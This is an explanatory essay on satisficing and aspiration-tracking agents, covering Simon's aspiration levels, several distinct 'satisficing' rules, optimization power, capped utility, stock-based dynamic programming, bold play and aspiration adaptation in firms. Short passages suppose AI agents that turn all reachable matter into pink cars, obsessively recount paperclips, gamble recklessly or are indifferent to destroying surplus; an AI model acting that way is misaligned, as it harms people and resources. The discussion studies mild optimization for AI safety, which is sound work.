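# Aspiration-tracking agents: does acting on achieved progress limit optimization pressure?

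## What is an agent that acts on how much it has already secured?

An aspiration-tracking agent is a human or artificial decision-maker that tracks how much of something it has secured and chooses its next action based on how far that amount is from a target. A salesperson who stops calling customers once the month's sales reach the quota behaves this way. A maximizer instead always picks the action it expects to yield the most of what it measures, however much it already has.

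The idea of acting on a target comes largely from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people look for options that are good enough because they usually can't find the best one. Psychologists, economists and students of organizations developed the idea further. AI safety researchers took it up later because an artificial agent that aims for a set amount might optimize less hard than one that aims for as much as possible, and so do less harm where its instructions are wrong. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "aiming for a set amount" means, and writers have used the word "satisficing" for at least five different rules.

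### The house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) describes a man selling his house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. An offer that meets this price is satisfactory and has a pay-off of 1, while any other offer has a pay-off of 0. He has to answer each offer before he hears the next, and he accepts the first one that meets his price. Simon calls this kind of threshold, or target, an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychologists.

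A rule that scores offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both as 1 ignores the fact that $25,000 is better. Simon replies that the owner may never have both offers at the same time, and that if each extra dollar is worth rapidly less to the owner, the two-valued pay-off is a fair approximation to what he cares about.

A maximizing calculation can also produce the acceptance price. In an appendix, Simon lets the owner set a new price each day and works backward from a last day on which the owner is sure to sell. The best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the owner can expect to get if he does not sell that day and sets his prices optimally afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives daily, equally likely to lie anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day he takes whatever is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the day before he should refuse anything lower. Half of that day's possible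 offers are above $15,000, and they average $17,500. If he gets a lower offer, he waits and receives $15,000 on average. His expected amount across both cases is $16,250, so that is his best acceptance price one day earlier.

So an agent that uses a threshold may still be a maximizer. Another example is the "secretary problem", which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research. An employer sees candidates in random order, cannot call anyone back, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. The optimal method is to reject roughly the first 37 percent, then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them.

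Simon's owner does not normally calculate the best price, since he would need to know how likely every future offer is. He starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until he sells. Simon was concerned throughout with how much computation choices require. He tried the approach on two chess positions, and looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best line cut roughly 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than 100. In the 1955 paper, he claims only that good-enough choices are feasible, not that they are safer or gentler than optimal ones. He first called the procedure "satisficing" in a follow-up article a year later.

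### Some terms

For example, an agent that makes paperclips might have a target, T, of 9 clips. It compares T with X, the total number of clips gained over the whole task. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected value is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it could meet. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) add memory to this definition. Their policy gives probabilities for the agent's next action and next memory state, based on the current states of the world and the agent's memory. That memory can hold a record of past gains. Without such a record, an agent can act on what it has secured only if it can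 see the amount in the world, for example as a pile of clips on a table.

The tally is the agent's own record of how much it has secured so far. It can be wrong, for instance when a camera counts the same clip twice. The agent may also be counting a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. For example, it counts clips when its designers want papers that stay together.

### Five rules under one name

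The house seller's rule is sequential search. The agent examines options a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in the order they come, and takes the first one whose value V(aᵢ) is at least T. If nothing qualifies within some period, it lowers T and keeps looking. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) applies this rule to a learning program facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The program tries machines at random until the average payout of one exceeds the target, then keeps playing that one. A higher target makes the program more selective. If the two best machines win 60 and 40 percent of the time, a target of 50 percent admits only the best one, so satisficing is the same as maximizing.

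An agent that satisfices on the expected total accepts any whole policy for which E[X] ≥ T, where E[X] is the expected total under that policy and T is the threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) uses "satisficing" in this sense, as does *Other-izing*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The agent may pick any acceptable policy. In Arbital's example, the threshold is 0.95 and one policy has an expected utility of 0.98. The agent may follow that policy, or it may roll dice and follow a worthless policy 3 percent of the time, since 0.97 × 0.98 is still just over 0.95.

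A capped-utility agent has a utility function that rises with the total X up to the target T and is flat beyond it. The agent picks the policy with the highest E[min(X, T)], so it is still fully a maximizer, even though the quantity it maximizes cannot exceed T.

Maximizing the probability of reaching the target means picking the policy with the highest P(X ≥ T). Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, called this the "P model" and presented it alongside models that maximize expected value or minimize variance. Artinger and colleagues point out that the P model is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of Simon's two-valued pay-off. That pay-off is 1 on success and 0 on failure, so its average is the probability of success.

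The option with the highest average reward is not always the one most likely to reach a given threshold. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) treats a good average and a good chance of success as separate objectives, again using slot machines. If a machine's rewards follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the chance that one play pays at least M is Φ((m − M)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If M is 9, two machines that average 10 and 9.5 both have means above the threshold. But with a standard deviation of 5, the first pays at least 9 about 58 percent of the time, while the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5, does so about 84 percent of the time.

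Reverdy and colleagues also consider how sure the agent must be that its choice meets the threshold. It has to learn the averages by playing, and no finite number of plays gives certainty. An agent that insists on certainty therefore never stops exploring, even if its threshold is modest, while one that accepts, say, 95 percent confidence stops after a finite time.

Finally, an exact-target agent picks a policy for which E[X] = T, so expecting to overshoot T counts as a miss, just as expecting to fall short does. Dima and colleagues study a general version in which the expected totals of several quantities must fall inside a given set. In their shopping example, the goal is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, at no more than one euro apiece. They attribute the single-number version to decision transformers, which are neural networks that take a desired return as part of their input.

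Artinger and colleagues describe the resulting understanding of satisficing as fragmented, which seems fair. Commenters on Armstrong's post argued at length about whether an agent with a ceiling on its utility was the real satisficer, until Armstrong concluded that the two sides agreed on the facts and disagreed only about words.

### Nine paperclips

The choice of rule strongly affects what the agent does. Armstrong's agent has a target of 9 paperclips, and one of his commenters offered it a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ clips. If the gamble otherwise produces none, the expected total is 10, so an agent that satisfices on the expected total accepts, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. A capped-utility agent counts the 10¹⁰¹ clips as 9, so it values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and prefers a sure 9. As the commenter noted, the formulas differ only in where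 the cap is applied, with min(E[X], 9) for the first agent and E[min(X, 9)] for the second.

A few more plans separate the remaining rules.

| Plan | Expected total | Expected capped total | Chance of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 clips for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 clips for certain | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 clips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 clips for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
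| 9 clips with probability 0.5, otherwise none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁰¹ clips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Whether an agent that searches sequentially accepts a risky plan depends on how it scores the plan. Simon proposed a strict test that requires every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory. Only the sure 9 and the sure 20 pass, and the agent takes whichever it finds first.

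The capped-utility agent and the probability maximizer share the same two top plans, and each is indifferent between them. The agents choose differently when no available plan is certain to reach the target. Offered only the sure 8 and the coin toss for 9, the capped-utility agent takes the 8. The probability maximizer takes the coin toss because it counts 8 clips as no better than none. A hard threshold can therefore make an agent gamble recklessly when the safe option falls just short.

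The exact-target agent accepts the sure 9 and the 90 percent chance of 10, and it rejects the sure 20. It also rejects the astronomical gamble, but only because the odds are slightly too good. It would accept that gamble at a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, which makes the expected total exactly 9, because its rule constrains only the average and not how extreme the individual outcomes can be.

All of these plans start from zero. Suppose instead that the machine has already made 4 of its 9 clips. Let x be the tally, F the number of clips still to come, and T the target. Then min(x + F, T) = x + min(F, T − x), and the chance that x + F reaches T is the chance that F reaches T − x. If its tally is right, a capped-utility agent or a probability maximizer with 4 clips therefore acts on the gap between its tally and its target, and chooses as a new agent with a target of 5 would.

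Rules about the expected total are less clear-cut, because requiring a certain average at the start does not determine what the agent should demand halfway through. Another commenter on Armstrong's post illustrated this with an imaginary game show. Sally wants an expected total of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she goes home with 8 clips or advances to a round in which the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. If she still aims for 9 after winning the toss, she takes the first offer, and her average over both outcomes is only 8.5. To average 9, she has to hold out for 10 whenever she wins. An agent like Sally therefore needs a tally, a target and a rule for how the target applies as the task proceeds.

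### Pressure in bits

One can measure how hard an agent optimizes, at least in principle. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and calculating log₂(1/fraction). The score is in bits, and each additional bit means the fraction is half as large. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is a quarter and the score is 2 bits.

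Yudkowsky suggests that the same reasoning extends to plans, ranked by their expected utility. Optimization pressure is then how strongly an agent's choice narrows the field toward high-ranking plans. Picking the best of 1,024 equally likely plans takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Picking at random from the top quarter takes 2, because the agent only narrows 1,024 plans to 256. (Plans drawn this way score about 3.4 bits on average, since most rank above the quarter mark, but plans drawn at random from all 1,024 already average 1.4.) Quantilizers, a proposed type of agent, work roughly this way, choosing at random from some top fraction of an ordinary range of actions.

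The count depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the agent, which is often hard to know, and it ignores effort. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing them gives vastly different scores. The count is still adequate for comparing agents that choose from the same list of plans.

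For an agent that satisfices on the expected total, the target sets a minimum for the count of bits but no maximum. If 256 of the 1,024 plans reach the target and the agent picks one of them at random, it exerts 2 bits. But if its search happens to begin with the most extreme plan, it accepts that plan, which is the one a maximizer would have chosen. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* makes this objection with the example of a 0.95 threshold, which a policy with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets.

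Capping utility leaves a different problem, because it removes the pressure to increase the amount beyond the cap but not the pressure to increase the probability of reaching it. In the example from *Mild optimization*, an AI has utility 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks one with a 0.999 chance, and there is always a higher probability to aim for. This agent would turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so made it very slightly more likely that at least one car was pink.

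The two kinds of pressure can differ greatly for the same choice. Suppose half of the 1,024 paperclip plans yield 9 clips or more on average, and the most reliable plan yields 9. Choosing that plan takes 1 bit if plans are ranked by the number of clips, since it falls in the middle of the list, but 10 bits if they are ranked by the chance of reaching the target, since it comes first. Armstrong expects something similar from an agent with bounded utility that has already made its clips. It may keep counting them obsessively, since each recount can make it a little more certain that there are nine.

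## Why would past gains change what an agent does next?

Many agents don't need a tally of past gains to decide what to do next. One example is a paperclip maximizer with linear utility, meaning that every extra clip adds the same amount of utility no matter how many there are already. If it has made x clips and will make F more, its expected total is E[x + F] = x + E[F]. Every plan includes the same x, so x doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses.

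Standard reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximize the expected sum of its numerical rewards, so its earlier rewards matter only if they affect what it can still collect. For example, a robot rewarded for picking apples stops when its basket is full because it has no room for more, and it would start again if someone handed it an empty basket.

For past gains to matter in themselves, the utility function has to bend somewhere.

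### The same gamble at different tallies

Suppose a capped-utility agent has a cap of 10. It can take 2 units for certain or a gamble with an even chance of 6 units or nothing. The gamble is worth 3 units on average, so an agent with linear utility always takes it.

At a tally of 0, the capped-utility agent also takes the gamble, since neither result reaches the cap. At a tally of 8, it takes the sure 2, which brings the total to 10. The gamble is worth only 9, because winning would bring the total to 14, which counts as 10, and losing would leave it at 8. At a tally of 10, the agent is indifferent, because nothing it does can raise its utility.

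| Tally | Utility with the sure 2 | Expected utility with the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | gamble |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | gamble |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | either |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | sure 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 | sure 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | either |

The agent stops gambling at a tally of 6. Once the tally passes 4, part of the prize would exceed the cap and be wasted. That part grows with the tally until the gamble is no longer worth the risk.

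An agent that maximizes its probability of reaching 10 switches later. At a tally of 7, the sure 2 would leave it at 9, which it counts as a failure, while the gamble succeeds half the time. So it gambles at 7, where the capped-utility agent has already become cautious, and takes the sure 2 only at 8.

### Only two shapes make the tally irrelevant

An agent that maximizes expected utility and always prefers more to less will make the same choices among gambles regardless of its past gains only if its utility function is linear or exponential. The statistician Johann Pfanzagl studied this property in 1959, and Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) later applied the idea to decisions made in sequence.

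The proof is short if the utility function u is smooth. An agent that already has w judges a further gain of x by u(x + w), while an agent starting from nothing judges it by u(x). If the two always choose alike, both functions rank all gambles in the same order. Two utility functions can do this only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other, so

u(x + w) = k(w) · u(x) + m(w),

where k(w) is positive and neither k nor m depends on x. Taking the slope of both sides with respect to x removes m and leaves u′(x + w) = k(w) · u′(x). Setting x to 0 shows that k(w) = u′(w)/u′(0). Now write g(x) for u′(x)/u′(0), and the condition becomes

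g(x + w) = g(x) · g(w).

The only smooth functions that turn sums into products like this are exponentials, so g(x) = e^(λx) for some constant λ. If λ is 0, the slope of u is constant, so u is linear. Otherwise u(x) = a + b·e^(λx), where b has the same sign as λ so that u rises.

Exponentials have the property because adding w to every possible outcome multiplies every e^(λx) by the same number, e^(λw), which can't change which option comes first.

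An agent with exponential utility can be cautious without tracking what it has. Suppose its utility is u(x) = −e^(−x/5) and it faces the same choice as before. It regards the gamble as equivalent to a sure 2.15 units, which is more than the sure 2 on offer, so it gambles whether its tally is 0, 8 or a million. Replacing the 5 with a 4 makes the agent slightly more averse to risk. The gamble is then equivalent to a sure 1.97, so the agent takes the sure 2 at every tally. Howard and Matheson worked with this "delta property", which means that raising every prize in a gamble by some amount raises its sure equivalent by the same amount.

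An appendix to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) starts instead from the premise that adding the same unrelated gamble, with an average of zero, to both options never changes an agent's choice. If such an agent maximizes expected utility and prefers more to less, its utility is again linear or exponential. So for any other utility, uncertainty about how much the agent has can change its choice, even if its estimate is right on average.

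The theorem applies only to agents that maximize expected utility. Sally, the game-show contestant who wanted an expected total of 9 paperclips, values clips linearly but still needs to keep a tally of them, because she compares an average with a target instead of looking for the highest average.

### Adding the tally to the state

The theorem has a practical counterpart in dynamic programming, the usual method for computing a good policy. The method starts at the last step and works backward, as Simon's house seller did to set his daily prices. At each state of the world, it finds the best action, given that the agent will act optimally afterwards. It assumes that the best action in a state doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

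This assumption fails when utility is capped. Suppose the agent from the table reaches a room where it must choose between the sure 2 and the gamble, and it is equally likely to arrive with 0 units or 8. Its expected utility is (3 + 9)/2 = 6 if it always gambles and (2 + 10)/2 = 6 if it always takes the sure 2. If it gambles when it has 0 and takes the sure 2 when it has 8, its expected utility is (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, which no rule based only on the room can match.

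In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that this is true in general for tasks with a fixed number of steps in which late rewards count as much as early ones. Without a tally of past rewards, dynamic programming can exactly optimize only linear and exponential utilities. Computing the full probability distribution of future totals for each state, instead of a single value, doesn't allow it to optimize any others.

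The remedy is to make the tally part of the state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call it the agent's "stock", and their policies choose actions based on both the state of the world and the stock. In the simplest case, the agent adds each reward to its stock. The designer picks the starting stock, and a convenient choice is the negative of the target. An agent that should collect three apples starts at −3 and moves to −2, −1 and 0 as it picks them, so its stock is its tally minus its target. To get two apples from the same agent, the designer starts it at −2.

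Many reinforcement learning programs discount later rewards, which makes the bookkeeping slightly harder. A reward that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is a number such as 0.9. The update is then

new stock = (c + r)/γ.

The division converts the gap into the units of the next step. Suppose the target is 9 and the agent gains nothing on its first step. Its stock goes from −9 to −10, because 10 units on the next step are worth 9 on the first. Under this rule, the stock plus the discounted future rewards always equals the overall total minus the target, all multiplied by a factor that depends only on the time. The agent can therefore control the total by considering its current stock and the rewards still to come, without remembering the rest of its history.

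Ávila Pires and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott with introducing the stock in 2011 and note that David Kreps outlined something similar in 1977. Operations researchers have also studied "target-level" decision processes, in which the state includes the amount still needed to reach the target.

The range of objectives that Ávila Pires and colleagues can handle is newer. If the task has a fixed last step and no discounting, their methods can optimize the expected value of any function of the final stock. Discounting narrows the range, because the agent's preferences must stay the same when the units change. The range is narrower still for endless tasks with discounting, where the guarantees require a function with no jumps and a limit on its steepness. In the table, x is the final stock when the stock starts at minus the target.

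| What the agent maximizes | Function of x | Where the guarantees hold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected total | x | tasks with a last step, and endless tasks with discounting |
| The expected capped total | min(x, 0) | the same |
| Closeness to the target | −\|x\| | the same |
| Closeness to the target, with large misses weighted more | −x² | tasks with a last step |
| The chance of exceeding the target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | tasks with a last step |
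| The chance of exceeding the target by a fixed margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | tasks with a last step and no discounting |

Capped utility is among the easiest objectives to handle here. A total capped at T equals T + min(x, 0), where x is the total minus T. The bend is therefore at a stock of zero, where the total equals the target, and a gap of zero is zero in any units. A bend at a fixed margin of 2 clips above the target would have to be rescaled at each step, because discounting changes how much a clip is worth over time.

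Unlike the exact-target agent, an agent that minimizes its distance from a target of 9 clips would refuse a 9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ clips, because this gamble misses the target by about 18 clips on average. It will almost certainly produce nothing, which contributes about 9 clips to that average, and the tiny chance of a huge overshoot contributes the other 9.

An agent that maximizes its chance of exceeding a target can procrastinate forever in a task with no time limit. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a world with two actions. One ends the task with a reward of 1, while the other gives nothing and leaves the agent where it was. The agent only cares whether its total is above zero, so collecting the reward tomorrow is as good as collecting it today. If a planning method assumes the agent will collect the reward later, waiting one more step appears to lose nothing. The same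 can be true at every step, so the agent may never collect the reward. A capped-utility agent with a target of 1 avoids this problem, because a discounted reward falls further short of the target the longer the agent waits.

Tracking the stock also lets an agent pursue an objective that no utility function can express. Under Simon's strict test, a plan with a one in a billion chance of falling short is as unacceptable as one that always falls short. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their methods can optimize this all-or-nothing criterion in tasks with a last step and no discounting. The criterion is an extreme form of caution, and it may leave the agent with no preference among plans when none is certain to meet the target.

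Capped utility produces milder caution. Bäuerle and Ott devised the stock for agents that maximize the average of their worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. They showed that such an agent can be treated as a capped-utility agent with a target well chosen for the task. This makes sense because both agents ignore differences among the best outcomes and focus on avoiding shortfalls.

### Hunger as a gap

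Animals inspired some of this work. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce "drive", the mismatch between their internal state and a stable one. For example, an animal eats to reduce its hunger. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin turned this into a reinforcement learning model in which the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the animal's drive.

Suppose an animal's drive is the square of the gap between its food level and its ideal level, and its reward for eating is the resulting drop in drive. If it starts 5 units short, its drive is 25. A 2-unit helping narrows the gap to 3 and lowers the drive to 9, for a reward of 16. A second helping lowers the drive to 1, for a reward of 8. A third puts the animal 1 unit above its ideal level, where the drive is again 1, so the reward is 0. A fourth would raise the drive to 9, for a reward of −8. The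 helpings are identical, so the rewards differ only because of how much the animal has already eaten.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this is a special case of a general method. Let f be the function of the final stock that the designer wants to maximize. Without discounting, the designer can set the reward at each step to f(new stock) − f(old stock). When the rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final value of f minus its starting value. An ordinary reinforcement learning program that can observe its stock and maximizes these rewards will then maximize the expected final value of f. So an aspiration-tracking agent may be an ordinary maximizer with the target built into its rewards.

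An agent with several needs, such as food, water and warmth, keeps a separate stock for each, and the drive measures the overall distance from the ideal state. This version penalizes excess as well as shortage, so an overfed agent would work to become less full. Ávila Pires and colleagues remark that a sated animal wouldn't actively drive itself back toward hunger, and they offer a version in which only shortages count. That version amounts to a capped utility for each need, and once every need is met, the agent has no reason to do anything further.

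The agent divides its stock by the discount factor γ at every step, so a deficit grows over time, much as an unfed animal gets hungrier. But a surplus grows too, whereas an animal's surplus shrinks as it digests its food.

### Bold play

In the examples so far, capping made the agent more cautious as it approached its target, but a target can also make an agent less cautious. The classic illustration is a gambler who has $50, cares only about reaching $100, and can bet any amount he has on red at an American roulette table. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability 18/38, or about 47 percent.

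If he stakes all $50 at once, he succeeds about 47 percent of the time. If he bets $1 at a time until he has $100 or nothing, his chance is about 0.5 percent.

The second figure follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q the chance of losing it, and h(k) the chance of success with k dollars. After one bet the gambler has k + 1 or k − 1 dollars, so

h(k) = p · h(k + 1) + q · h(k − 1).

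Rearranging shows that each extra dollar adds q/p times as much to his chance as the dollar before it, where q/p is 20/18, or about 1.11. Adding up these steps from $0 to $100 gives him a chance of 1/(1 + (20/18)⁵⁰) from the halfway point, or about 0.5 percent. Betting $10 at a time instead of $1 raises his chance to about 37 percent, which is still lower than with a single bet.

Small bets fail because the gambler stakes more money in total, and he loses about 5 cents to the casino on average for every dollar he stakes. A single $50 bet costs him $2.63 on average. With $1 bets, he plays about 940 rounds before he finishes, so he stakes about $940 and loses $49.49 on average, nearly everything he had.

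Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* that with unfavorable odds, the gambler can't do better than "bold play", as *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* recounts. This means staking everything he has or exactly what he needs to reach the target, whichever is smaller. With $25 he bets it all and needs to win twice, which happens about 22 percent of the time. With $75 he bets only $25. If he loses, he still has $50 for another attempt, so he succeeds about 72 percent of the time.

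To prove that bold play is optimal, one can check that no single departure from it helps. Measure money as a fraction of the target, and let F(x) be the chance of success under bold play with a fraction x. Suppose the gambler makes some other bet, after which he will have s if he wins and r if he loses, and then plays boldly. He must have started halfway between r and s. The departure doesn't help as long as

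F((r + s)/2) ≥ p · F(s) + q · F(r).

*Bold Play is Optimal When the Trials are Unfair* outlines a proof that this always holds. Because F has no jumps, the inequality only needs to be checked for fractions that come from repeated halving, like 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Starting from any of these, bold play reaches the target or goes broke in a limited number of bets.

An agent that maximized its expected money would not bet at all, since every bet loses money on average. Here the target makes the gambler take risks, but only because it is a hard threshold. A capped-utility agent with the same $50 and a cap of $100 would also refuse to bet, because it values every dollar up to the cap equally. The gambler stakes everything because he counts $50, or even $99, as no better than nothing.

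His boldness also depends on the odds. If he wins 20 times in 38 instead of 18, betting $1 at a time gets him to $100 about 99.5 percent of the time, against about 53 percent for a single bet of $50. Sheldon Ross proved that such "timid play" is optimal when the odds are favorable. An agent that maximizes expected money would instead stake everything on every round, since that gives the highest average, and go broke the first time it lost. The same target therefore makes an agent bolder than a maximizer when the odds are unfavorable and far more cautious when they are favorable.

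An artificial agent is most worrying when it is well short of its target and has only poor options. It may choose the most extreme of them, then become less active once it succeeds. Whether firms and foraging animals take similar gambles when they fall behind is an empirical matter.

### Turning down more

Philosophers have asked whether it is reasonable, or morally acceptable, to turn down something better because one already has enough. Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that it is. In one of his examples, someone has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. He would enjoy a free chocolate bar or soft drink that is close by, but he doesn't bother to get one. It seems harsh to say he has done anything wrong.

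Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two senses of "good enough". In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it lies above a fixed level. In comparative satisficing, it is good enough if it comes reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could achieve, for instance by making half of the largest possible improvement.

Only absolute-level satisficing uses a tally of past gains. Suppose the fixed level is 10 and the agent can improve matters by 2, 5 or 10 units. At a tally of 0, it has to choose the 10. At 8, any of the improvements will do, and at 12 it need not improve anything. At −20 it can't reach the level, and Hurka's absolute-level view then requires it to do everything it can, just as a maximizing view would. An agent that satisfices comparatively, with a standard of half the best available improvement, accepts the 5 or the 10 in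 all of these cases. Its past gains don't affect its choice, and the same is true of an agent with linear utility.

Hurka finds the absolute-level view attractive for pleasure and contentment. He sees no moral demand to make reasonably happy people ecstatic. He rejects the comparative view for these values because it implies that a bystander who could remove all of someone's intense pain without any sacrifice would do no wrong by removing only a reasonable percentage of it.

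For achievement, Hurka thinks maximizing is more plausible. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and it seems wrong to say that their duty to develop their talents ends there. Hurka doesn't claim this intuition is conclusive, and someone who thinks people have no duty to develop their talents won't share it. But the contrast suggests that whether it makes sense to stop depends on what is being counted.

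Bradley (2006) raises a more damaging objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*. He examines several versions of the view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, and argues that every version allows people to prevent a better outcome in order to bring about a worse one. Suppose that 10 units of happiness are enough, and that a village will enjoy 15 if nobody interferes. Someone who sabotages the harvest and lowers the total to 10 has still produced a good enough outcome. A threshold alone doesn't distinguish this saboteur, who destroys something good, from Slote's diner, who merely fails to fetch a snack.

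Capped utility has the same gap. An agent with a cap of 10 and a tally of 15 is indifferent between keeping the extra 5 units and destroying them, so it has no reason to avoid destroying them if that is slightly more convenient.

Bradley also considers versions that excuse an agent from doing its best only when the best would require a personal sacrifice, and argues that these fail too. Richard Yetter Chappell has since proposed a stronger version, which Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, calls a big step forward. Chappell sets a threshold for how burdensome an act is, rather than how good its outcome is. A person may choose an act with a less than ideal outcome only if every better alternative is both excessively burdensome and more burdensome than the chosen act. This rules out the saboteur, who could do better by staying at home.

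Joe Slater has objected that much depends on when two acts count as equally burdensome. Suppose a man gives away all his savings, which is more than morality requires, and picks a slightly less effective charity because his mother worked in its field. If small preferences don't affect how burdensome an act is, he acts wrongly, which seems too strict. If they do, then a rescuer who enters a burning building at great risk is allowed to save two people instead of three because he slightly dislikes the third.

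Slater also objects that an act just beyond the limit on burdens could do enormously more good than any act within it. Weber takes this as a sign that there is no fixed limit, and he proposes a ratio between burdens and benefits instead. He and Chappell both hold that a person may stop when doing more would be too burdensome. On their views, the diner's good lunch excuses him only because, after eating it, the chocolate bar isn't worth the walk to him.

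## Do targets stay put once they are met?

The agents described so far keep the target they start with, except for Simon's house seller, who adjusts his price as offers come in. In most models of people and organizations, the target moves, usually up after success and down after failure. A result that meets the target this year may then fall short of it next year, so it is less clear that having a target limits how hard an agent optimizes.

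### Last year's results

Richard Cyert and James March proposed the best-known rule in 1963, in a book on how firms behave. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe it, an organization sets its target by looking at its past target, its own past performance and the past performance of comparable organizations. Each of these has a weight that reflects how much attention it gets:

new target = a × old target + b × own performance + c × others' performance.

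Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a firm starts with a profit target of 100.

| Year | Target | Own profit | Others' profit | Profit minus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| 2 | 103 | 120 | 100 | +17 |
| 3 | 107.5 | 120 | 100 | +12.5 |
| 4 | 109.8 | 120 | 100 | +10.2 |
| 5 | 110.9 | 105 | 100 | −5.9 |

The firm beats its target for four years, and the target rises each time. In year 5 it earns 105, which would have easily beaten the year 1 target but now falls short. If it keeps earning 105, the target drops to 106.9 in year 6 and to just under 105 in year 7, when the same profit is enough to meet it.

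The starting target's influence halves every year. If profits stay constant, the target settles at (b × own + c × others')/(b + c), which is 60 percent of the firm's own profit plus 40 percent of the others'. Because this lies between the two, the firm meets its target in the long run only if it does at least as well as its peers. A firm that earns 120 while its peers earn 140 ends up with a target of 128 and misses it, however low its original target was.

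Some field evidence supports this kind of adjustment. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* reports that both the previous target and the gap between performance and target had positive effects on the current target, as in earlier laboratory experiments. Interviews discussed by Schwartz (2008) in *The role of aspirations and aspirations adaptation in explaining satisficing* suggest that success and rising targets are linked, but in a more complicated way.

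### Several goals and no common scale

Cyert and March's rule adjusts a single target, but a firm may want both profit and market share without knowing how much of one to trade for the other. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten developed "aspiration adaptation theory" for such cases in 1962 and published it in German. Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) gave the first account in English.

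In the theory, each goal has a scale with a limited number of levels. One level for each goal makes a point on a grid, and this point is the agent's target. The agent doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but it can find out about any particular one, much as a chief executive can ask the departments whether they could deliver it. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, a lecture, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

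1. If the current point is feasible, the agent tries to raise its most urgent goal by one level. If that is infeasible, it tries the next most urgent goal, and so on.
2. If the current point is infeasible, the agent lowers one particular goal, the "retreat variable", level by level until it reaches a feasible point. Then it tries to raise its goals again.
3. If the current point is feasible but every single raise is infeasible, the agent stops and carries out the plan that belongs to this point.

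For example, suppose a firm treats profit as its most urgent goal and market share as its retreat variable. The table gives the highest profit, in millions, that it could earn at each market share.

| Market share | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 15% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 2 | 1 |

In year 1 the firm starts with a target of 2 million in profit and 10 percent market share. It raises the profit goal to 3 and then 4 million. Since 5 million is infeasible at that market share, it raises the market share goal to 15 percent. No further raise is feasible, so it stops. Had market share been the more urgent goal, the firm would have ended at 2 million and 25 percent. It never compares these two results to determine which is better.

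In year 2 a cheap rival arrives, and the firm can no longer reach last year's target of 4 million in profit and 15 percent market share. It lowers its market share goal to 10 percent, but the target is still out of reach, so it lowers the goal again to 5 percent. The target is now feasible, and the firm can raise its profit goal to 5 million. This combination was feasible in year 1 too, but the firm didn't find it then because it had no reason to lower any goal.

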